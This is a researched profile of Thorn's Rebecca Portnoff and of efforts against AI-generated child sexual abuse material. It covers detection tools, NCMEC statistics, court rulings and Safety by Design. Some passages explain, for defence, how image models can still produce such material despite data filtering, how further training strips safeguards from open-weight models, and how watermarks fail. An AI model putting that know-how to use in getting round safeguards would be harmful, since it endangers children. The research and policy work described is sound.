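# Rebecca Portnoff and Safety by Design against AI-generated child sexual abuse material

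## Who is Rebecca Portnoff, and what did she work on before generative AI?

Rebecca Portnoff is a computer scientist who leads data science and AI at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. AI developers deal with her mainly because of Safety by Design, a 2024 initiative by Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, for which she sought commitments from companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta. By then she had spent more than a decade working on machine learning and child safety, most of it on software that helps investigators and online platforms find abuse in more data than any team of people could read.

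Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. AIG-CSAM is CSAM made or altered with generative AI, ranging from fully synthetic images to edited photographs of real children. In the United States, companies report suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The 2022 reports contained over 88 million files of CSAM and other material related to child sexual exploitation, according to Portnoff (2024), in *Engaging with ML/AI*. Princeton Alumni Weekly puts the 2023 figure at over 100 million.

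### From Princeton to Thorn

Portnoff graduated from Princeton in 2012 with a computer science degree and a thesis on machine learning and natural language processing. She recalled in Forensic Focus' *Dr. Rebecca Portnoff, Head of Data Science, Thorn* that in her final year she was choosing between graduate school and a corporate job when she read a book about human rights abuses against women and girls. The book was *Half the Sky*, by Nicholas Kristof and Sheryl WuDunn. She decided to work on the problem but had "little to no clarity", she told Princeton Alumni Weekly, about what a computer scientist could contribute.

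Portnoff went to the University of California, Berkeley, for a doctorate in security and machine learning. There she began cold-calling charities, police officers and "really anyone who would talk to me" to ask how technology could support them better, as she describes in Thorn's *Meet the Team* (2023). Those conversations led to her dissertation on using machine learning against child sexual abuse and other illegal activity online.

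Portnoff was introduced to Thorn through her church. Portnoff (2016) wrote in *Women in Tech* that a friend there had a sister at an anti-trafficking charity, and the sister knew someone at Thorn. By March 2016 Portnoff was a Thorn research fellow, still working on her doctorate, and wrote that she had no interest in building tools "unless they are used to reduce human suffering". She was Thorn's head of data science by October 2023 and is now its vice president of data science and AI. She is also a trustee of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove CSAM from the internet. According to the IWF's *Dr. Rebecca Portnoff*, she is one of MIT Technology Review's 35 innovators under 35.

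### Extracting products and prices from criminal forums

Two papers from 2017 describe what she was building as a student. They deal with text rather than images, and address the complaint she had heard by phone that investigators have far more text than they can read.

Criminals use underground forums to buy and sell stolen goods, data and services. Anyone who wants to know what a forum trades in has to read its posts and understand the jargon. In *Tools for Automated Analysis of Cybercriminal Markets*, Portnoff, Afroz and colleagues (2017) proposed automating the reading with supervised machine learning, in which people label a sample of posts by hand and a program fits a statistical model that can label the rest. The tools determine whether a post offers something or seeks to buy it, identify the product, and extract the price. An analyst can combine the results across a forum to see what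 it trades in and which users specialise in what. One case study compared users who sold hacked accounts in bulk with users who sold their own accounts.

Precision and recall measure how well such a tool performs, and both matter for the tools Thorn later built. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category, and recall is the share of items in the category that the tool flags. A tool that flags everything has perfect recall but very low precision, so researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, which equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A low value for either measure pulls the score down, so precision of 0.9 with recall of 0.3 gives an F1 of 0.45.

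Before this work, analysts mostly searched forums by keyword. *Mapping the Underground*, a follow-up by Bhalerao, Aliapoulios and colleagues, including two of Portnoff's co-authors, gives an F1 of 0.61 for the keyword search in the 2017 paper and reports that machine learning beat it on both precision and recall. Portnoff also worked on a companion paper, *Identifying Products in Online Cybercrime Marketplaces*, in which Durrett, Kummerfeld and colleagues labelled data from four forums and found that a model fitted to one loses accuracy on another because the forums serve different markets. An investigator who turns to an unfamiliar forum therefore has to label new data or accept more mistakes.

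### Linking sex advertisements to their owners

The other paper is closer to Thorn's mission. In *Backpage and Bitcoin* (2017), Portnoff, Huang and colleagues studied Backpage, a classified advertising site that traffickers were known to use. They tried to work out which ads had the same owner, rather than judge from an ad's text whether it advertised a trafficking victim, because there were almost no reliable examples to learn from. One owner advertising many different women across several states at a high rate is a strong indicator of trafficking, while an independent sex worker's grouped ads look quite different. Investigators were already grouping ads by phone number and email address, but both are easy to replace.

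The first technique was stylometry, which identifies authors by how they write. The team had 1,164,663 ads from 2008 to 2014 and treated ads with linked phone numbers or email addresses as one author's work, which gave 336,315 authors. They dropped exact duplicates and ads of fewer than 50 words. Then they built three sets of ad pairs, each with 2,500 pairs by the same author and 5,000 by different authors. No author appeared in more than one set. For each pair, the program measured how much the two ads overlapped in their words, word pairs, character sequences, parts of speech, names and line breaks, and a logistic regression turned those overlaps into a probability that the same person wrote both.

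Trained on one set of ads and tested on another, the model recognised 89.54% of same-author pairs and wrongly matched 1.13% of pairs by different authors. With a standard set of writing-style features, the figures were 83.06% and 16.93%. Some of the apparent errors may have been correct matches. In one "false" match, the two ads had identical text but different phone numbers. The same owner could have changed phones, or somebody else could have copied the ad, and the researchers had no way to tell which.

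Even a 1.13% error rate produces many false matches when the number of comparisons is large. The team later collected 741,275 ads over four weeks, which form about 275 billion possible pairs, nearly all by different authors. At the tested rate, comparing every ad with every other would yield about three billion false matches, so writing style is useful only after something else has narrowed down which ads to compare.

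Payments did the narrowing. Visa and Mastercard had stopped processing payments for Backpage's adult listings in July 2015, and the site had switched to Bitcoin, whose ledger is public. The ledger shows amounts and wallet addresses, not names. A new payment first waits in a public holding area, the mempool, until the network confirms it. Backpage did not wait for confirmation and published a paid ad as soon as the payment appeared, so an ad and its payment surfaced at almost the same moment. The method used this coincidence in four steps:

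1. The team saved the contents of the mempool every minute and picked out payments to the company that processed Backpage's Bitcoin.
2. They collected every adult ad in 67 US regions every hour, with the time at which it appeared.
3. They worked out what each ad had cost from its locations and from how often the owner had paid to move it back up the page.
4. They linked an ad to a payment if the two fell within one minute of each other and the amounts agreed to within 2%.

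To check the method, the researchers bought ads themselves, paying for eleven of them from a single wallet. Eight of those payments each matched only the correct ad. The other three each matched two ads, and the stylometry model identified the correct one every time.

Results on other people's ads were much weaker. Of 54,799 payments in the four weeks, 5,310 matched exactly one ad, and 47,785 matched several. The team found 30 wallets that seemed to connect ads with different contact details, but in 20 of them most of the connections were false. They extracted 15 new "owners" after checking ad titles by hand. In one case, five seemingly separate businesses, four around San Francisco and one in north-eastern Texas, appeared to belong together. In a stricter test, only two of the 47 wallets with at least two exact matches led to ads with consistent contact details, and one of those was the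 researchers' own. About four fifths of all ads were free, so they left no payment to trace.

The paper proves that the link exists and can work, but does not establish how often it works on strangers. It also did not test whether the groups it found were traffickers. It is useful to investigators because it cuts hundreds of thousands of ads to a handful that deserve a closer look, which is how Portnoff and colleagues present it. Thorn had an early stake in the research, as a funder and as one of three organisations using the tools or planning to. Julie Cordua, Thorn's chief executive at the time, said in NYU Tandon's *Follow the Bitcoin to Find Victims of Human Trafficking* that such research helps investigators find children faster.

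### How Thorn's software detects abuse material

At Thorn, Portnoff's work shifted from text to images and video. She lists its aims as identifying victims sooner, stopping the spread of images of past abuse, and preventing abuse. Most of the detection relies on two techniques, which fail in different ways.

Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of known abuse files. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash is based on the picture's appearance and stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the file. Video is harder to match because abuse may occupy only a small part of a long recording. Thorn uses perceptual hashing to find the visually distinct scenes in a video and a classifier to score how likely each scene is to contain abuse. The hashes of the abuse scenes then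 serve as the video's fingerprint. Platforms have had this tool since 2020.

Matching is fast and seldom wrong, and a platform can use it without anyone having to look at the picture again. But it can only detect photographs whose hashes are already on the list. Somebody has to find a new photograph, confirm what it is and add its hash before matching can detect it, yet new photographs are the most likely to show a child who is still being abused.

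A classifier is meant to fill this gap. Developers train it on images that people have labelled as abuse or not, which is difficult because few organisations may lawfully hold the abuse images. Training adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups. The harmless images matter as much as the abuse images, because without plenty of adult pornography and ordinary family photographs, the model could learn to flag nudity, or children, instead of abuse. Developers then test it on images they kept out of training.

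The classifier gives each file a score, and whoever runs it must choose a threshold above which files are flagged. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent pictures, so the right one depends on who is using the classifier. An investigator with a suspect's hard drive can sort the files by score and start with the highest, in the hope of reaching unknown victims early. A platform sends flagged uploads to moderators, who remove and report what they confirm as abuse.

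Safer is Thorn's product for platforms. AWS (2023), the Amazon cloud business that hosts Thorn's tools, credits Safer with finding more than 2.8 million potential CSAM files. That count doesn't show how many of those files reviewers confirmed or how many others Safer missed, and both are needed to judge the classifier.

### False alarms and the objection to scanning

The arithmetic that spoiled pairwise comparison on Backpage also applies to image classifiers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a classifier catches 95% of abuse files and wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent ones. If a platform runs it on a million uploads, of which 100 are abuse files, the classifier finds 95 of them. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 innocent files, so fewer than one flag in fifty is correct.

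| Invented example | Files | Abuse files | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform, low threshold | 1,000,000 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Platform, high threshold | 1,000,000 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 44% |
| Seized hard drive, low threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 45 | 95% |

The first and last rows describe the same classifier at the same setting, but precision rises from 1.9% to 95% because a larger share of the files are abuse material. A tool that works very well for detectives can therefore overwhelm a platform's moderators with false alarms, and an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows the mix of files it was measured on. The middle row assumes a threshold that cuts the false-positive rate to 0.01% but misses 15 more abuse files.

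Critics of scanning object first to those false alarms. A flagged image may be a parent's photo of a rash, taken for a doctor, or a teenager's private picture, which a stranger then has to inspect. Someone who is mistakenly reported can lose an account or have the police come to their door. Critics also object that even if the classifier never made mistakes, scanning private files would mean searching everyone, without prior suspicion, to find a few. When messages are end-to-end encrypted, the service can't read them, so the search has to happen on the user's own device. Critics fear that governments would later demand the same search for other kinds of content.

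Thorn mainly replies that the amount of abuse material and exploitative messages far exceeds what human moderators could ever review. AWS calculates that, at one second per file, a single analyst would need nearly three years without sleep to view what platforms reported in 2022. Working forty hours a week, the analyst would need about twelve years. The aim of stopping re-victimisation also gives Thorn's side a privacy argument. The child in the picture has a claim to privacy too, and loses that privacy again every time somebody shares the file.

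The reply is partly convincing on error. Having a person review each report before it goes out will catch many mistakes, but it also exposes more innocent pictures to strangers. A platform can also raise its threshold, but that leaves more abuse material in circulation. On privacy, the volume of material means that large-scale review needs software, but it doesn't determine which places should be open to review. The same classifier can run on a public forum, a cloud backup or an encrypted conversation between two people.

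## How does she say generative AI harms children and slows investigators?

Investigators had long been able to assume that a photograph of abuse showed a real child who had been abused. In *Generative ML and CSAM*, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) warned that image generators were about to make that assumption unreliable. Their report, dated 24 June 2023, was a joint project of Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory.

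### The 2023 warning

Open-source developers had made AI-generated adult pornography steadily more realistic, and offenders were already using the same models to produce CSAM. Thorn examined a sample of online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse and found that less than 1% of the CSAM shared there was photorealistic and computer-generated, though the share had risen consistently since August 2022. The count would have missed any fakes realistic enough to pass as photographs. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which reviews research on the risks of open-weight models, cites the figure as evidence that such material was still rare.

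Thiel and colleagues expected images indistinguishable from photographs to be common "in the very near future" and warned that realistic AIG-CSAM could severely hinder investigations if it became highly prevalent.

The 2023 report was right about realism. The IWF, a British charity of which Portnoff is a trustee, describes the AI material its analysts see as often indistinguishable from photographs of abuse. Its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic CSAM in 2025 (*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, IWF, 2026), and full-motion video is now common. But the charity still calls AI's share of the CSAM it handles "comparatively small". The volume of AI material has grown steeply, as the 2023 report suggested it would, but AI images have not displaced photographs.

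### Four causal claims

A year later, Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) set out the harm as four claims about cause and effect:

1. Synthetic files add to the material that investigators have to sort, so finding a child in danger takes longer.
2. Offenders make sexual images of children whom nobody had abused before and new images of known victims, and use AI to scale up grooming and extortion. Children also use such images to bully each other.
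3. The spread of AIG-CSAM desensitises people and increases demand for CSAM, and engaging with it is linked to contact offending, meaning hands-on abuse.
4. AI models give offenders advice on abusing children and avoiding detection.

The evidence for these claims varies a good deal.

### The haystack

Portnoff uses the image of a haystack to explain how generative AI slows investigators. She told Forensic Focus that generators can make thousands of new images in minutes, while the backlog of reports already includes children in danger. She said anything that adds to the time needed to find them "is a real problem".

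Investigators use hash matching to set aside known files, many of which have circulated for years, so that they can concentrate on new ones. Every freshly generated image counts as new, so someone has to work out whether the child is real. If that took ten minutes per file, to use an illustrative figure, an analyst would need about four working weeks to check a thousand images that took an offender a few minutes to generate.

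An analyst who wrongly decides that an image is synthetic may abandon a real child. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) suggest that fear of this mistake is one reason companies often leave AI images unlabelled when they report them. They add that AI editing of genuine photographs can obscure details investigators need to identify a child.

According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, its staff categorised more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. Companies flagged just over 11,000 in the same period, even though NCMEC added an option for this to its reporting form in October 2023. NCMEC therefore does most of the sorting, which is the best evidence that synthetic files take up investigators' time.

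Those 158,000 files accumulated over three years, while companies sent NCMEC 61.8 million files in 2025 alone. The system was also struggling for other reasons. A Stanford report, summarised by the US National Criminal Justice Association in April 2024, found that many tips were incomplete or inaccurate and that outdated technology and laws were holding the authorities back. Portnoff does not claim that AI created the backlog. In Pondering AI's *Generating Safety Not Abuse with Dr. Rebecca Portnoff*, she said that AI-related reports made up less than half a percent of NCMEC's total and that the jump in their number was the reason to pay attention. NCMEC's figures count files and reports rather than hours, so they do not show how long the delay is for a child waiting to be found.

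### What NCMEC's counts include

NCMEC received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports did not involve generated images, so the increase from 2024 does not mean that generated images rose twentyfold in a year.

Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of these reports, and NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) describes Amazon's reports as containing "no actionable information". NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains that they concerned potential CSAM Amazon had detected in datasets for training AI. Amazon told Bloomberg, in a statement quoted by MediaPost, that it scans training data, including data from the public web, to find and remove known CSAM. Its reports therefore mainly reflect the company finding existing abuse material before a model could learn from it.

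| Subject of the AI-related reports in 2025 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Potential CSAM in training data, reported by Amazon | 1,100,000 |
| CSAM in training data, reported by others | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AIG-CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as chat-based grooming | 3,000 |
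| A link to AI, but too little information to say what | 200,000 |

NCMEC has since changed how it presents its yearly counts of reports involving generative AI. An earlier version of its web page on generative AI listed 1.5 million reports for 2025 alongside its counts at the time for 2023 and 2024. The current version lists "more than 400,000" for 2025, which excludes Amazon's reports. By that count, reports involving generative AI rose about sixfold in a year and made up roughly 2% of the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received on all subjects.

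About 182,000 reports concerned people possessing, generating or trying to generate AIG-CSAM, the figure closest to what Portnoff describes. This isn't a count of images, since some attempts may have failed and one report can contain many files. The total also depends on how thoroughly companies search for the material. According to MediaPost, OpenAI made about 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier, which could reflect more misuse, more users or better detection.

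Researchers have misread these figures. *Position* (2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, cites more than 440,000 reports of "AI-generated material" in the first half of 2025. That exceeds NCMEC's approximate full-year total excluding Amazon's reports, so it almost certainly includes files found in training data. The paper compares this figure with 7,000 reports in 2023–2024, but NCMEC's counts for those two years total nearly 72,000.

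The claim that offenders get advice from AI is plausible, but the public counts in the table can't confirm it or show how common it is. Such cases might be among the 3,000 reports of "other" exploitation, a category that also includes grooming and other abuse.

### Real children in synthetic images

The evidence of harm to identifiable children is much stronger. NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims of AIG-CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them, so finding a synthetic image can also reveal a child who needs protection offline.

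Portnoff also describes offenders fine-tuning models on images of abuse from years earlier to produce new images of the same children. This removes much of the protection that hash matching gave survivors, because a newly generated image isn't a copy of anything on the hash list of known abuse images.

Offenders also use fabricated images for extortion. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture and the offender generated one to use as blackmail. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research by Thorn and NCMEC which found that, among reports of financial sexual extortion with identifiable tactics, 11% involved threats with fabricated images of the child.

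Some of the people who make these images are minors themselves, who use "nudify" apps to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nudes. In a Thorn survey, one in ten minors said they knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. This doesn't mean that one in ten makes such images, because several pupils can know of the same incident. In later Thorn research, a small number admitted making them, and their motives were arousal, curiosity, peer pressure, revenge or a wish to bully. In the same research, 84% of teenagers and young adults recognised that the images harm the person shown. Portnoff finds this encouraging, but young people also told Thorn that the tools are very easy to find through search engines and app stores.

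The child in the picture suffers the humiliation or the threat whether or not anyone who sees the image goes on to commit abuse.

### Does fictional material lead to abuse?

The harm of AI-generated sexual images is disputed when the children in them don't exist. In 2024 Thorn wrote that research "indicates a link" between engaging with such material and contact offending. A link doesn't establish that the material causes abuse, because people already inclined to abuse children may seek it out.

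In a 2025 paper to which Portnoff contributed in a personal capacity, Ó Ciardha and colleagues list seven kinds of harm, including the possible path into offending. They describe two ways this could happen. Some people may build up a tolerance to legal pornography and move on to synthetic abuse images. Others, who have a sexual interest in children but have never acted on it, may try synthetic images because these seem safe or legal, and then lose their inhibitions. The second route is at least easy to imagine, since 40% of adults in a UK survey thought AIG-CSAM was legal or weren't sure.

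The studies they cite have conflicting results. In an anonymous survey of CSAM users on the dark web, those who viewed it more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. But some population studies, including one from the Czech Republic, found lower rates of sexual offending where pornography, including CSAM, became easier to obtain. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that such natural experiments are hard to interpret because many other things change at the same time. The survey is also hard to interpret, because an existing wish to abuse children could explain both the heavy viewing and the attempts at contact. The survey and the Czech study also predate current image generators.

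The opposing argument comes partly from the philosophers Moen and Sterri, who argued in 2018 that computer-generated images and other fictional material may not be inherently harmful if no real child is involved, and might give some people an outlet that prevents abuse. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that models may have learned from real abuse images, that offenders often depict real children, and that nobody supervises how people use the material the way a clinic would supervise a controlled drug. They conclude that the claim of harmlessness needs "extraordinary evidence".

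Their first two replies are strong for AIG-CSAM as offenders make it, but weaker for a wholly fictional image from a model trained without abuse imagery, where the case for harm rests mostly on normalisation and escalation. They often qualify that case with "may", and they acknowledge scant evidence of a direct link between beliefs that minimise harm and the risk of offending. They also leave open whether carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from AIG-CSAM, could help some people avoid offending. The paper discloses that Buckley used to lead child safety at Google and that Thorn provides services to technology companies, some of which develop generative AI.

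### The Seventh Circuit ruling

US prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with producing obscene AI images of children, distributing them, sending them to a minor and possessing them at home. They conceded that the images showed no actual child. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the possession charge in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, an opinion by Lee (2026). The other three charges remain.

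The judges reasoned from Supreme Court precedents:

- *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home.
- *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) lets states punish possession of CSAM even there, because real children suffer in its production and circulation.
- *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) holds that this reasoning doesn't extend to images made without real children.

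Anderegg's alleged images were obscene, showed nobody real and were in his home, so the court applied *Stanley*.

The government had made much the same case as Portnoff, arguing that offenders could use the images for grooming, that the images normalise abuse, and that investigators would waste limited resources searching for children who don't exist. According to the full text in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the court answered that the Supreme Court had rejected these arguments in 2002. On investigators' resources, the earlier ruling held that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech. The judges in Anderegg held that the extra work for investigators could not justify punishing private possession, but they did not find that synthetic images create no extra work.

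The precedent allows for new evidence on contact offending. The Supreme Court had asked for a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, and the Seventh Circuit found that prosecutors had only repeated their old arguments. The Seventh Circuit's own review of the research was inconclusive. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2021 that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside the offence. But in 2012 it concluded that most research did not show that viewing CSAM causes sex offences in the absence of other risk factors.

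The ruling covers only part of what Portnoff describes. It doesn't apply to edited photographs of real children, which the Supreme Court expressly set aside in 2002. It also limits what the government may punish, whereas Portnoff asks companies to stop their models from producing the material at all. In a separate concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined, Lee cited NCMEC on the growing burden for investigators and asked the Supreme Court for guidance. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Court to clarify the law.

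Lee raised an argument that prosecutors had not made, that the market for AI-generated images might affect demand for real abuse material on which models can train, because researchers have found CSAM in a major dataset for training image generators. That would raise many of the concerns behind *Osborne*. Jankowicz (2026) argues in *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims* that the presence of CSAM in training data means actual children were "necessarily" used in making AIG-CSAM. Portnoff's account of the technology doesn't support "necessarily". She told Pondering AI that a model can also produce such images through compositional generalization, combining what it learned from harmless pictures of children with what it learned from adult pornography. Whether real abuse material contributed to a particular image therefore depends on what its model trained on, and the court had no record from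 which to judge that.

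## What does Safety by Design ask of AI developers, and do the measures work?

Safety by Design asks companies to build in protections as they develop, release and maintain a product, instead of adding them after harm occurs. Thorn's 2024 paper, with Portnoff as first author, applied the idea to generative AI. Seven companies contributed to the paper, so part of the industry helped write its own standard. They included AWS and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

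### Nine commitments, 23 measures

| Stage | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Develop | Source training data responsibly and keep CSAM out of it; stress-test models and act on the results; include content provenance designed with misuse in mind |
| Deploy | Guard products against abusive content and conduct; host models responsibly; encourage developers to take ownership of safety |
| Maintain | Stop services from widening access to harmful tools; invest in research; fight CSAM on platforms |

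The paper turns these commitments into 23 measures and assigns each to the organisations that can carry it out. Developers carry out most of the measures before release, such as checking training data and testing the model. Model hosts should assess models before offering them to users, and data hosts should look for CSAM in the datasets they store. Social platforms should find, report and remove CSAM, whether or not AI made it. Search engines should delist services that "nudify" pictures of children. A company can have several roles, and the paper lists Google as an example under all five.

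Each measure also has ratings for impact and scope. Impact is either "incremental", a positive step, or "significant", which the paper equates with a game-changing intervention. Scope is narrow if one organisation can act alone and wide if several may have to coordinate. The idea is to begin with measures that are significant and narrow.

| Measure | Mainly for | Impact | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
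| Avoid data sources known to contain CSAM | Developers | Significant | Narrow |
| Keep children and adult sexual content apart in training data | Developers, data hosts | Significant | Medium |
| Include content provenance by default | Developers | Significant | Wide |
| Assess models before giving access | Model hosts | Significant | Wide |
| Detect, report and remove CSAM | Social platforms | Significant | Medium |
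| Delist "nudify" services | Search engines | Significant | Narrow |
| Describe child safety steps in the model's documentation | Developers, model hosts | Incremental | Narrow |

The contributors rated the impact of 16 of the 23 measures as "significant", so the ratings do little to rank them. The ratings are also estimates rather than measurements.

Under Safety by Design, a host should refuse any model optimised to produce AIG-CSAM. If a model can produce it without being optimised to, the host should either wait to offer the model until the developer has fixed the problem, or run it on the host's own servers, where the host can filter requests and prevent downloads. Sites that host other people's models often can't test every upload, so they may rely on a child safety questionnaire that the developer fills in. The answers are reliable only if the developer is honest and well informed.

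### The same duties for open-weight models

Portnoff expects developers who let anyone download their models to follow Safety by Design too. The 2024 paper covers both open and closed releases, and Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the initiative's first year published that October, says "Open weight ≠ open season". Developers of open-weight models must clean their training data, give users a way to report problems and document their tests for misuse. Thorn also wants them to fund research into safeguards that survive tampering.

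Developers of closed models have more control over misuse than developers of open-weight models, though both have the same duties. The developer of a closed model can inspect requests, block outputs and ban users. Once people run a model on their own computers, the developer can do none of this, and users can remove any filter that came with it. An open-weight developer therefore has to make the model safe before release, while a closed-model developer can keep correcting problems afterwards.

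For content provenance, the 2024 paper recommends combining metadata with a watermark, an invisible signal in the image itself, and asks open-weight developers to make the model add the watermark as it generates. By October 2025 Thorn had found that simple metadata was too easy to strip and that adoption of provenance across open-source releases was "nearly zero". Part of the problem is technical. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues note in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that watermarks that are harder to remove tend to be easier to copy onto other images. Investigators fear mistaking photographs of real abuse for synthetic images, and a forged watermark could cause that mistake.

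Thorn's other lesson was that model hosts and search engines were "untapped chokepoints". They did not consistently assess uploads or delist abusive tools, although one decision by a large host can affect many users. Thorn based its review partly on companies' self-reported information, which it had not verified.

### Why removing abuse images is not enough

LAION-5B is a public index of more than five billion captioned web images, which developers used to train popular image generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published an audit that found more than 3,200 suspected CSAM entries in the index. Outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them. The true number was probably higher, because searches for known hashes miss new material.

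That is still fewer than one entry in a million, but a model can sometimes reproduce a training image, which in this case would be a picture of a real child's abuse. This is a strong reason to remove every such entry. Removal also makes a model somewhat harder to misuse, but it can't guarantee that the model won't be able to produce AIG-CSAM, because compositional generalization can happen without any abuse images in the training data.

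*Position*, of which Portnoff is joint first author, demonstrates the effect with harmless images. The researchers trained image generators on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, but none showing both. The models could still generate blond people wearing glasses if their training data included enough pictures of each.

For this reason, the 2024 paper asks developers of openly released image, video and audio generators to do their best not to train one model on both depictions of children and adult sexual content, though they can leave out either. Thorn acknowledges that excessive filtering could make a model worse at unrelated tasks. In 2025 it added that ordinary pornography filters may miss signs specific to CSAM, so developers also need specialised tools and expert review.

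### How well does filtering out children work?

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this approach most directly in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, a paper accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They first checked whether software can find the children in a training set by trying more than 20 detectors on images that people had already labelled. The detectors estimated age from faces, answered questions about a picture, searched captions for words such as "toddler", or combined these methods.

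The best detector found 93.9% of the images containing children, but it also flagged 35% of those without any. Suppose a training set has a billion images, 100 million of them showing children. A developer who removed every flagged image would leave about 6 million images of children in the set and discard 315 million images with no child in them. Another detector made fewer false alarms on a second test set but found slightly fewer children. The researchers estimated that the best methods would take between 10 and 476 years to label two billion images one after another. Running many processors at once cuts the time but raises the cost.

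They then trained image generators on two public datasets, with and without the filter, and tested whether the filtered models could still produce the unwanted combination. Because they could not lawfully or ethically use CSAM, they chose a child wearing glasses as a stand-in. Glasses, like nudity, can make a person more or less recognisable as a child. Human raters judged the results.

The researchers measured protection by the number of attempts a user needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With the filter, a user needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success, which corresponds to a success rate of about 23% per attempt. That was only a few more attempts than without the filter. The filter had some effect, since the children in the filtered models' images looked at least six years older.

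For open-weight models, further training by the user removed most or all of the protection. Even perfect filtering would not solve this. The researchers simulated perfect filtering by using a cartoon character created after a model's training had ended. The model could not draw the character at first, but it could after further training. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filters offer "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models".

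Creţu and colleagues removed every image of a child they could detect, including paintings and cartoons. Thorn asks developers to separate images of children from adult sexual content, which a developer could also do by removing the pornography and keeping the images of children. They did not train a model that way. They chose to filter out children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct", and they point out that an earlier image generator could still produce explicit pictures after its developers had filtered such pictures from its training data. The finding about further training probably applies to both approaches, since a user can train the model on the kind of images the developer removed.

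Other limits of the study leave more room for doubt. Glasses are a much simpler concept than sexual abuse, and the models were small by industry standards. The researchers expect filtering to be less effective on larger training sets, because the filters would miss more images of children. They also tested filtering alone, whereas a closed service normally has several safeguards, and a user may lose their account if a second safeguard detects an attempt. Filtering also had side effects. Some filtered models were worse at drawing a playground, and they drew mothers as older women.

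The results weaken the paper's "significant" rating for separating children from adult content, especially since that measure is aimed at openly released models, where filtering protected least. The case for removing CSAM itself is unaffected, and removing it also protects the children in those pictures. If a developer can't make an open-weight model safe before release, more depends on whether hosts can recognise the versions that offenders have specialised.

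### Testing a model without producing illegal images

Safety teams normally test a model by asking it for harmful output, but doing this for CSAM can be a crime. In the United States, even developers and reporting hotlines such as NCMEC are not allowed to generate it, according to *Position*. Police are allowed to, but they often lack the money or expertise to assess models. Some developers therefore test harmless substitutes, and others avoid the subject.

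The 2024 paper suggests an indirect test, which checks separately whether a model can make adult sexual content and whether it can make realistic pictures of children. A model that does both well and is also good at combining concepts can probably produce AIG-CSAM. This is a reasonable warning sign, but the test would flag many capable general-purpose models and can't show whether a safeguard against the combination works.

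Thorn also describes connecting a generator directly to a CSAM classifier, so that the tester sees a score instead of an image. The paper advises testers to consult lawyers. US law can treat an attempt to generate CSAM as a crime even if it fails, so hiding the image may not make the test lawful.

The United Kingdom has begun to change its law. In November 2025, the government told the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they tested for these abilities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The resulting act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, makes it an offence to possess or supply an AI model optimised to create CSAM. But a minister can permit relevant organisations to possess these models for purposes such as testing, according to the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act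 2026* (2026).

The act therefore allows organisations to carry out testing only with the minister's approval. It is taking effect in stages. Only certain provisions came into force on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWF. In *Position*, Portnoff and her co-authors ask policymakers to let vetted institutions carry out secure, limited tests of this kind.

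### Gaussian probing

*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Gaussian probing, which would avoid much of the legal problem because it never produces an image. Portnoff is a co-author, along with researchers from MIT, Boston University and Thorn. The method examines add-ons, small files that fine-tune an image generator for a particular subject or style. People share so many add-ons that no host could test each one by generating images, even if that were legal.

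The generators in the study start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges. Gaussian probing uses the same process but stops short of the picture:

1. The tester attaches the add-on to its base model and feeds in random noise, without a written request.
2. As the model processes the noise, the software records its activations, the numbers that pass between its internal layers.
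3. The software averages these numbers over all the steps and noise samples, which gives a signature of how the add-on changes the model.
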